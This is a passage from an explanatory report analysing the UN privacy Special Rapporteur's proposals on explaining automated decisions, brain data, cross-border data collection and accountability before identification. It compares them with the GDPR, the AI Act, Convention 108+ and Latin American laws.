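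Elena would also be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027. The Commission split the Digital Omnibus in two, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI half on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). That half is now law, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from most of these duties, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. A bank would reply that the article depends on the high-risk classification, which the Omnibus postponed.

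The Act also covers only AI. If the bank had programmed a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed a third of their income, the software would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but the GDPR would still apply.

### Convention 108+

Article 9 of Convention 108+ gives people the right to learn, on request, the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them. According to the treaty's explanatory report, which uses credit scoring as its example, applicants should learn the logic that led to a yes or a no, as well as the answer itself. Unlike the GDPR, the article does not limit this right to fully automated decisions. The article's text is therefore among the closest matches to what Brian Nougrères wants.

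Elena can't do much with the modernised treaty yet. It needs 38 ratifications to take effect, and in mid-2025 it was still a few short. Until then, the 1981 version applies, which gives people access to their data but not to the reasoning behind a decision. Even in force, the modernised treaty would mainly oblige governments to pass suitable laws, and Elena would normally rely on those laws in a dispute with her bank.

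### Four Latin American laws

In 2023, Brian Nougrères cited several national laws to show that states had already begun to legislate on transparency and explainability. These laws differ greatly in what they would let a person demand after an algorithm refused them a loan.

Ecuador's 2021 data protection act is the most generous. Under Article 12, the bank must tell Elena that it makes automated assessments and that she has a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on them. Article 20 applies to decisions based solely *or partially* on automated assessments. It lets her demand a reasoned explanation, the assessment criteria, the types of data used and where the bank got them, and lets her submit comments and contest the decision. Knowing the source would help her, because the outdated car loan may have come from a credit agency that will pass the same error to the next bank. Brian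 Nougrères adds in her 2024 report that a company may not make customers give up this right in advance in a standard-form contract, the kind banks use. But she also lists exceptions to the right, including decisions necessary for entering into a contract, and a bank would very likely argue that this exception covers a loan.

Uruguay's Act No. 18.331 also gives Elena rights before and after the decision. Article 13 requires the bank to tell her, before it collects her data, which criteria, processes and software it will use to assess her creditworthiness. After a refusal, Article 16 entitles her to information on the criteria and the program behind it. The requirement to identify the software is unusual, and it could help a journalist or regulator find out how many lenders use the same product. The criteria matter more to Elena, but a bank might satisfy the article with a general list such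 as income, debts and payment history. She would then have to request her own data separately to find the 600. Article 16, as Brian Nougrères quotes it, does not contain the word "solely", so Elena could argue that it covers partly automated decisions.

Peru offers the least. Article 72 of its regulations required a company to inform people without delay when it processed their data in a decision-making process that did not involve them. Elena would learn that the process existed but not why it led to a refusal, so Brian Nougrères cites Peru as an example of transparency and not of explainability. Article 23 of the act protects people from decisions based only on an automated evaluation of their personality or behaviour, but it exempts contract negotiations, which include loan applications. Elena could still defend her point of view, but she might not know the reasons for the refusal. Peru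 has since replaced the regulations that Brian Nougrères cites with new ones, in force since March 2025.

A 2021 Colombian law requires whoever rejects a loan application to give the applicant the "objective reasons for the rejection" in writing if she asks. The rule applies whether software or a loan officer made the decision, so the bank cannot avoid it by adding a human signature. Its weakness is that an objective reason can be very short. If the bank told Elena "Your debts are too high for your income," it would be giving an objective reason in good faith, but she would not learn what figure it used or how much that figure counted.

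| Source | Who must explain | What Elena gets | When | Partly automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Nougrères's principle | Not specified | The reasons, including data and logic | Not specified | Covered |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The controller | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Within one month of a request, or three if complicated | Only if the human adds little |
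| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, probably from December 2027 | Covered |
| Convention 108+, Article 9 | The controller | The reasoning behind the processing | On request, once in force and in national law | Covered |
| Ecuador | The controller | A reasoned explanation, the criteria, and the types and sources of data | Within ten days of a request | Covered |
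| Uruguay | The controller | The criteria and the program | Before collection, and on request afterwards | Arguable |
| Peru (2013 regulations, since replaced) | The controller | Notice of the process, without reasons | Without delay | Not covered |
| Colombia | Whoever rejects the loan | The objective reasons, in writing | On request | Covered, as are purely human ones |

Brian Nougrères asks for more than most of these laws because her principle has no exceptions for contracts and requires a complete explanation. The Vienna court had asked about an exhaustive explanation, but the CJEU called for a concise one that contains the relevant information. That seems the better rule for Elena, who needs the two or three facts that decided her case. Regulators can get the rest through their powers of investigation.

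The laws are more exact on nearly everything else. They identify who must answer and sometimes set a deadline, and the CJEU added a test for what counts as an explanation and a procedure for handling trade secrets. Brian Nougrères mentions no such procedure in the four Latin American laws. A state following her recommendation to legislate for explainability would do well to start with Ecuador's coverage of partly automated decisions and the CJEU's treatment of trade secrets.

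### If no explanation comes

In her 2024 report, Brian Nougrères turns to enforcement and develops her earlier point that legal provisions are not enough. She says that AI makes the problem worse and that states need accessible, effective procedures for people to enforce their rights. Her comparison of five countries shows what Elena could do in two of them.

In Spain, the applicant must first ask the bank, which is free unless the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. If the bank refuses, it must give its reasons and tell her she can complain to the Spanish Data Protection Agency or go to court. A complaint to the agency is free, and a non-profit group can bring it on her behalf. The agency has three months to decide whether to take the case and then six to rule on it. If she hears nothing in those six months, she may treat her complaint as upheld. Including the bank's one month to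 respond, the process could take ten months, or a year if the bank extends its deadline. Of the five countries, only Spain sets a deadline for ruling on a complaint.

In Ecuador the first step is faster, because the bank must answer within ten days. If it refuses or does not answer, Elena can complain to the data protection authority and start a constitutional action in court at the same time. The authority can order a company to stop processing data or to delete it. But the act does not specify what decisions the authority can reach on a complaint, and it sets no deadline for a ruling, so Elena may wait a long time.

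Elena can also go to court in Spain without first complaining to the agency. If the bank broke the GDPR, she can claim compensation for financial and other harm, such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan from another lender, but she would have to show that the breach caused the harm. This is easier to show for the outdated debt record, which led directly to the refusal, than for the missing explanation, which only kept her from finding out why she was refused.

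Brian Nougrères recommends that states provide prompt and accessible ways to handle complaints, restore rights and compensate people. She gives no figures on how many complaints succeed or how long they take. The Austrian case suggests that remedies can work much worse in practice than on paper. CK had won decisions from the data protection authority and a court by October 2019 in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to judges in Vienna to decide exactly what the company owed her.

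Elena's quickest remedy is probably to ask for a copy of her data, have the bank correct the car loan figure, and apply again. This works because her problem is a wrong figure that she can recognise. If the figure had been right but the model had weighed it badly, she would need the explanation.

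## Her proposals on cross-border data, brain data and transparency, 2024 to 2026

Elena could complain about her bank because it was in her own country and the law there covered it. Since 2024, Brian Nougrères has worked mostly on cases that the law covers less fully, and she began with the UN's own guidelines.

### A replacement for the UN's 1990 guidelines

In July 2024, Brian Nougrères asked the General Assembly to rewrite the guidelines on computerised personal data files that it had adopted in December 1990 (*Proposal for the updating of General Assembly resolution 45/95*). She writes that governments have copied these non-binding guidelines into national rules and that judges have cited them.

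Her main objection to the guidelines is their age. She lists the internet, smartphones, AI and neurotechnology, among others, and writes that none of these developments had taken place in 1990. This overstates the point slightly, since AI research dates from the 1950s, but few people encountered any of them in daily life in 1990. She also compares the guidelines with eight later documents. The guidelines do not mention impact assessments, or a right to object, to obtain compensation or to avoid automated decisions.

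Her draft has 24 principles, where the 1990 text has ten. Three of them deal directly with automated decisions:

- **Principle 11** closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR, including its exceptions, but adds an explanation to the safeguards that people keep when the exception is a contract or consent.
- **Principle 12** requires controllers to tell people which automated processes they use, what information goes into a decision, the reasoning behind it, and whether a qualified human checked its quality.
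- **Principle 13** entitles people to an explanation, on request, of the information and process behind a decision that affects them. The controller must also provide an accountable human who can start a review.

Elena would rely on Principle 13, which also covers refusals that an employee signs. The principle binds both controllers and processors, so if the bank had rented its scoring software from another company that handled her data, she could ask either company for an explanation. The explanation must accurately reflect the system's reasoning, a requirement from the NIST paper that Brian Nougrères had left unclear in 2023. She still sets no deadline and does not mention trade secrets.

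Principle 17, on precaution, could affect AI developers more than any of these. If the possible harm from processing is uncertain, the controller or processor must refrain from it or take precautions to avoid serious and irreversible harm. The principle also applies when nobody can determine the long-term effects, which is true of almost any general-purpose model. A strict reading would bar developers from training on personal data until they knew what people would do with the model, while a loose one would require only an impact assessment and some filters. Her draft does not settle who decides, although Principle 18 resolves doubts about interpretation in favour of the data subject.

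Her draft also seems to contain an oversight. Principle 6 lets states depart from Principles 1 to 4 for reasons such as national security, and from Principle 5 within narrower limits. Brian Nougrères kept this numbering from the 1990 text while adding fourteen principles, so the draft has no security exception to transparency or explainability. Read literally, it would require the police to tell a suspect that they were profiling him. Governments would surely want to change this before voting for it.

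### Brain data

Neurotechnology covers devices that record or alter brain activity, from surgical implants to gaming headsets. In *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies*, Brian Nougrères (2025) wants every country to regulate neurotechnology specifically, and offers definitions and principles for a model law that countries could adapt.

She accepts that neurotechnology may help to treat Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and depression. She worries that brain recordings can reveal predispositions that people do not know they have, and that someone who gains access to a connected device might steal the data or manipulate the user. She concedes that neurodata do not yet show what people are thinking.

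She defines *neurodata* as information that neurotechnologies obtain from the central or peripheral nervous system. The peripheral system includes the nerves in the arms and legs. But she defines *neurotechnologies* as technologies that record, interpret, alter or interfere with *brain* activity. A wristband that reads nerve signals at the wrist to control a computer may therefore not count as a neurotechnology, even though its data comes from the peripheral nervous system. A legislature could fix this by adding a few words to the definition of neurotechnologies. A larger omission is information about the mind that is inferred from other sources. For example, if an AI system infers from someone's typing or chat messages that they are depressed, that inference is not neurodata.

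Consent is the strictest of the eight principles. Nobody may collect or process neurodata without the person's prior, express and specific consent. Before starting a study or designing a product, developers must assess the risks to human rights, list preventive measures and plan how to check that those measures work. They should take precautions against serious and irreversible damage even without scientific certainty about its cause.

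AI is involved mainly in decoding brain signals, which mean little until software interprets them. A company training a decoder would need consent from every person whose recordings it used, and would have to limit techniques that could identify them. People could withdraw consent at any time, except where the data had been "irreversibly separated from identifying information". That exception is hard to reconcile with a statement she quotes from the Ibero-American Network, which considers the brain as unmistakable an identifier as a fingerprint. If so, removing a name may not make a recording anonymous. But a company would have a strong motive to claim that it did, since it might otherwise have to retrain its model if someone withdrew consent.

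The consent rule may also be too strict for medicine, because a doctor may need to record the brain activity of an unconscious patient, who cannot consent. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe allow other legal grounds for processing neural data where national law provides them, which seems more workable.

In one respect, though, the 2025 principles are looser than her draft of six months earlier. The 2024 text allowed the processing of neural data only for health care and for research aimed at relieving suffering or improving health, which would have ruled out collecting it with a gaming headset. It also put neural and health data on a list of data that nobody may record, so hospitals would have needed an exception. In 2025 she repeats the restriction when summarising the earlier draft but leaves it out of the new principles, without explaining why. Under the new principles, a company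 could collect brain data for any lawful and specific purpose if the person consents.

Accounts differ on where she presented this work. The Human Rights Council's *ID with Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* lists the report for the Council's early 2025 session in Geneva, and India's statement in the debate is dated 12 March (India, 2025). The United Nations' *Provisional list of special procedure mandate-holders, chairs of treaty bodies* (2025) scheduled her to appear before the General Assembly's Third Committee in New York on 21 October. That month, JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025) covered her call for a model law but placed it at the Council session, which had ended in April.

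It is plausible but unconfirmed that she took a new report to the General Assembly in New York. JURIST wrote that the October report built on her March findings, which suggests a second document. But the four recommendations JURIST listed are those of the January report, and the UN schedule doesn't list any report.

Governments may not agree that brain data need their own law. In its March 2025 reply, *UK Statement on the regulation of neurotech and data*, the United Kingdom preferred to focus on applying existing human rights frameworks. This is reasonable for hospitals, where rules on health data already apply, but less convincing for a headset that measures a player's concentration, because a company could argue that the readings are not health data.

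The UN Secretary-General took up a similar case in October 2026. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) describes a report, separate from Brian Nougrères's, which warns that courts might one day admit brain signals from gaming or wellness devices as evidence. The report calls for a ban on coercive and abusive uses. Her consent principle would help a player whose headset company wanted to sell the recordings, but it would help less against a court order, which she does not discuss.

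### Data collected directly from abroad

Suppose Rosa lives in a country whose data protection law covers only organisations established there. Her clinic sends her medical records to a company abroad for analysis. This is an international *transfer*, and the clinic is the exporter. If the foreign company is careless, the national regulator can order the clinic to stop sending records or to demand a stricter contract.

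Now suppose Rosa downloads a symptom checker from the same foreign company and types in her symptoms herself. The company gets much the same information, but there is no exporter, so the regulator has nobody in the country to give orders to and Rosa may have nobody there to sue. Brian Nougrères calls this *international data collection*. The main international documents do not define it, as apd.cat's *International data collection does not have a binding legal framework* (2026) reported.

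One principle in her 2024 draft was that states should protect people from data collectors with no office in their country and cooperate with each other, but she didn't specify any measures. She went further in a report that she presented to the Human Rights Council on 11 March 2026. According to *The Global Privacy Gap* (MacPhail, 2026), Brian Nougrères pointed out that anyone with an internet connection can become a collector, and that cookies let foreign companies record browsing histories and build profiles, often without meaningful consent. Some countries with weak rules serve as "data havens".

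CADE's *UN privacy expert warns of legal gaps* (2026) summarises the two main remedies she recommended. States should consider negotiating a treaty that specifically covers international data collection, and should extend their own laws to foreign organisations that collect data about their residents.

AI makes the gap matter more. People type their health worries, work documents and family quarrels into chatbots that companies run from other countries, as Rosa does with the symptom checker. Developers also copy personal data from public web pages to train models, and the people whose data they copy may never deal with them. A national law that covers foreign companies only when they offer a service to residents would apply to the chatbot but perhaps not to the copying.

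The EU's reply, in EEAS's *HRC61* (2026), was polite about the report and pointed to the GDPR, which already covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The EU called for global standards that protect privacy while letting data flow, but did not endorse a treaty.

The Netherlands supported this statement but sounded more alarmed. In *Interactive Dialogue*, its Permanent Representation in Geneva described foreign data collectors as "virtually present in our lives, but legally absent from our jurisdictions". It welcomed her recommendations and asked how best to develop a treaty or update an existing standard.

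The Dutch had reason to worry even though the GDPR can apply to companies outside the EU. In 2024 their data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had copied photographs of faces from the web, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU, that the GDPR did not apply to it and that the fine was unenforceable. Even when a law like the GDPR covers a foreign company, a regulator needs assets to seize or a foreign court willing to help.

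A treaty could provide that help only if the countries where the collectors are based join it. MacPhail records that China and Ecuador wanted a new binding instrument, while Estonia and the Nordic states thought existing regional instruments already set comprehensive standards and more countries should adopt them. Malawi and several other developing countries said they would first need support to build effective systems. In her closing remarks, Brian Nougrères put education and public awareness first, then repeated her call for cooperation and stronger international standards, possibly a treaty.

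National laws are probably the better place to start, because a parliament can pass one without waiting for other countries. A country could require foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a local representative, as the GDPR often does, so that its regulator has someone to deal with. This would work best on companies that want to keep their customers there. It would do little about a company that copies public web pages but sells nothing in the country, so regulators still need agreements with each other for such cases.

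### Accountability before identification

Brian Nougrères made her most practical proposal on 20 May 2026 at CPDP, an annual data protection conference in Brussels. Brian Nougrères (2026), in *Transparency by Default*, objected that online services ask people to log in, create a profile or scan their face before anyone can check who will be accountable for the data. She wants to reverse the order. Before an organisation asks people to identify themselves, and before it transfers their data, they and the regulators should be able to inspect:

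- who is accountable;
- the purpose;
- the legal authority or justification;
- any onward disclosure of the data.

Her proposal would use Convention 108+ as its legal basis and work through technical standards for "evidence artefacts", which are standardised, verifiable records attached to a flow of data. She said a working group of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC was developing them. Regulators could then check these records in advance, whereas they now mostly investigate after a breach or complaint.

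The legal basis is weaker than she suggested. The modernised treaty had 34 ratifications in June 2026, four short of the number it needs to take effect, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé* (2026). The treaty obliges states to make controllers disclose their identity, purposes, legal basis and recipients, but does not require this disclosure before a login. A voluntary code of practice could add that requirement, and legislators could make it compulsory.

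She said that data now pass through chains that include "AI service layers", so such a chain is a fair test of the idea. An airline might have an AI assistant that rebooks passengers after a cancelled flight. One company runs the chat window, another supplies the language model, and the model can call on other services, such as a hotel search or a fraud check on a payment. The assistant starts by asking for a name and booking number.

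The proposal works well if the chain of companies receiving the data is fixed. Before the first question, the airline could display a record that names itself as the controller, rebooking as the purpose and the ticket contract as the legal ground, and then lists those companies. Few stranded passengers would read it, but a browser could check it for them and warn them if something was missing.

It becomes harder when the assistant chooses services as it goes. The airline may not know at the start whether a passenger will need a hotel, or which other companies the hotel service uses. The airline could solve part of this by fixing a list of permitted services, obtaining a record from each, and blocking the assistant from sending data to any other. A log could then show the passenger where her data actually went. This would restrict what the assistant can do, but an airline probably shouldn't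 send out a passport number if it can't list who might receive it.

A record also contains only what a company declares. If the model supplier promises not to train on passengers' messages, the record documents that promise and makes a breach easier to prove. Someone still has to discover the breach, which may require access to the supplier's systems. Brian Nougrères expects regulators to monitor processing "in real-time", but she did not explain how they would find enough staff to do it.

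The check would also work better before identification. A passenger might write that she is stuck in Lisbon after an operation before the assistant asks who she is, so the airline should show its record before she can type anything. Her proposal would make chatbots more accountable to their users. But developers who copy personal data from the web to train a model never ask anyone to identify themselves, so the proposal would leave that kind of collection to the treaty and national laws she called for in March.

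### What governments have taken up

Similar wording in UN resolutions is poor evidence that governments followed her advice. In resolution 53/29, the Human Rights Council called for AI systems to be transparent and for decisions made with their support to be adequately explainable. Her report on AI recommended much the same, but the Council adopted the resolution in July 2023 and her report is dated 30 August that year. The Council also wanted explainability to take account of the level of risk to human rights, which her conclusions do not propose.

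In December 2024, five months after she had asked the General Assembly to rewrite its 1990 guidelines, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/175, in which it recalled the guidelines by their original date and title. Five months is a short time to negotiate a replacement, so the Assembly was not rejecting her request. But it had still not rewritten the guidelines by March 2026, when the Netherlands welcomed her recommendation to update them.

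Governments that credit her by name or title provide better evidence. In the Nordic-Baltic States' *Interactive Dialogue with the SR on the right to privacy* (2026), eight countries said they shared her view that a data collector's absence from a country should not lead to impunity, in almost the exact words of her 2024 draft. However, they endorsed a principle, and MacPhail's account suggests they saw existing instruments as the way to apply it.

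Her draft has also drawn attention in Latin America. Remolina Angarita (2026) devotes a section to it in *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana*, a study on updating the region's standards. The study presents his personal opinions and does not commit any government. She adopted his formula for a good explanation in 2023 and cites his 2015 book for the term "international data collection", so some of the ideas he found in her draft came from his own work.
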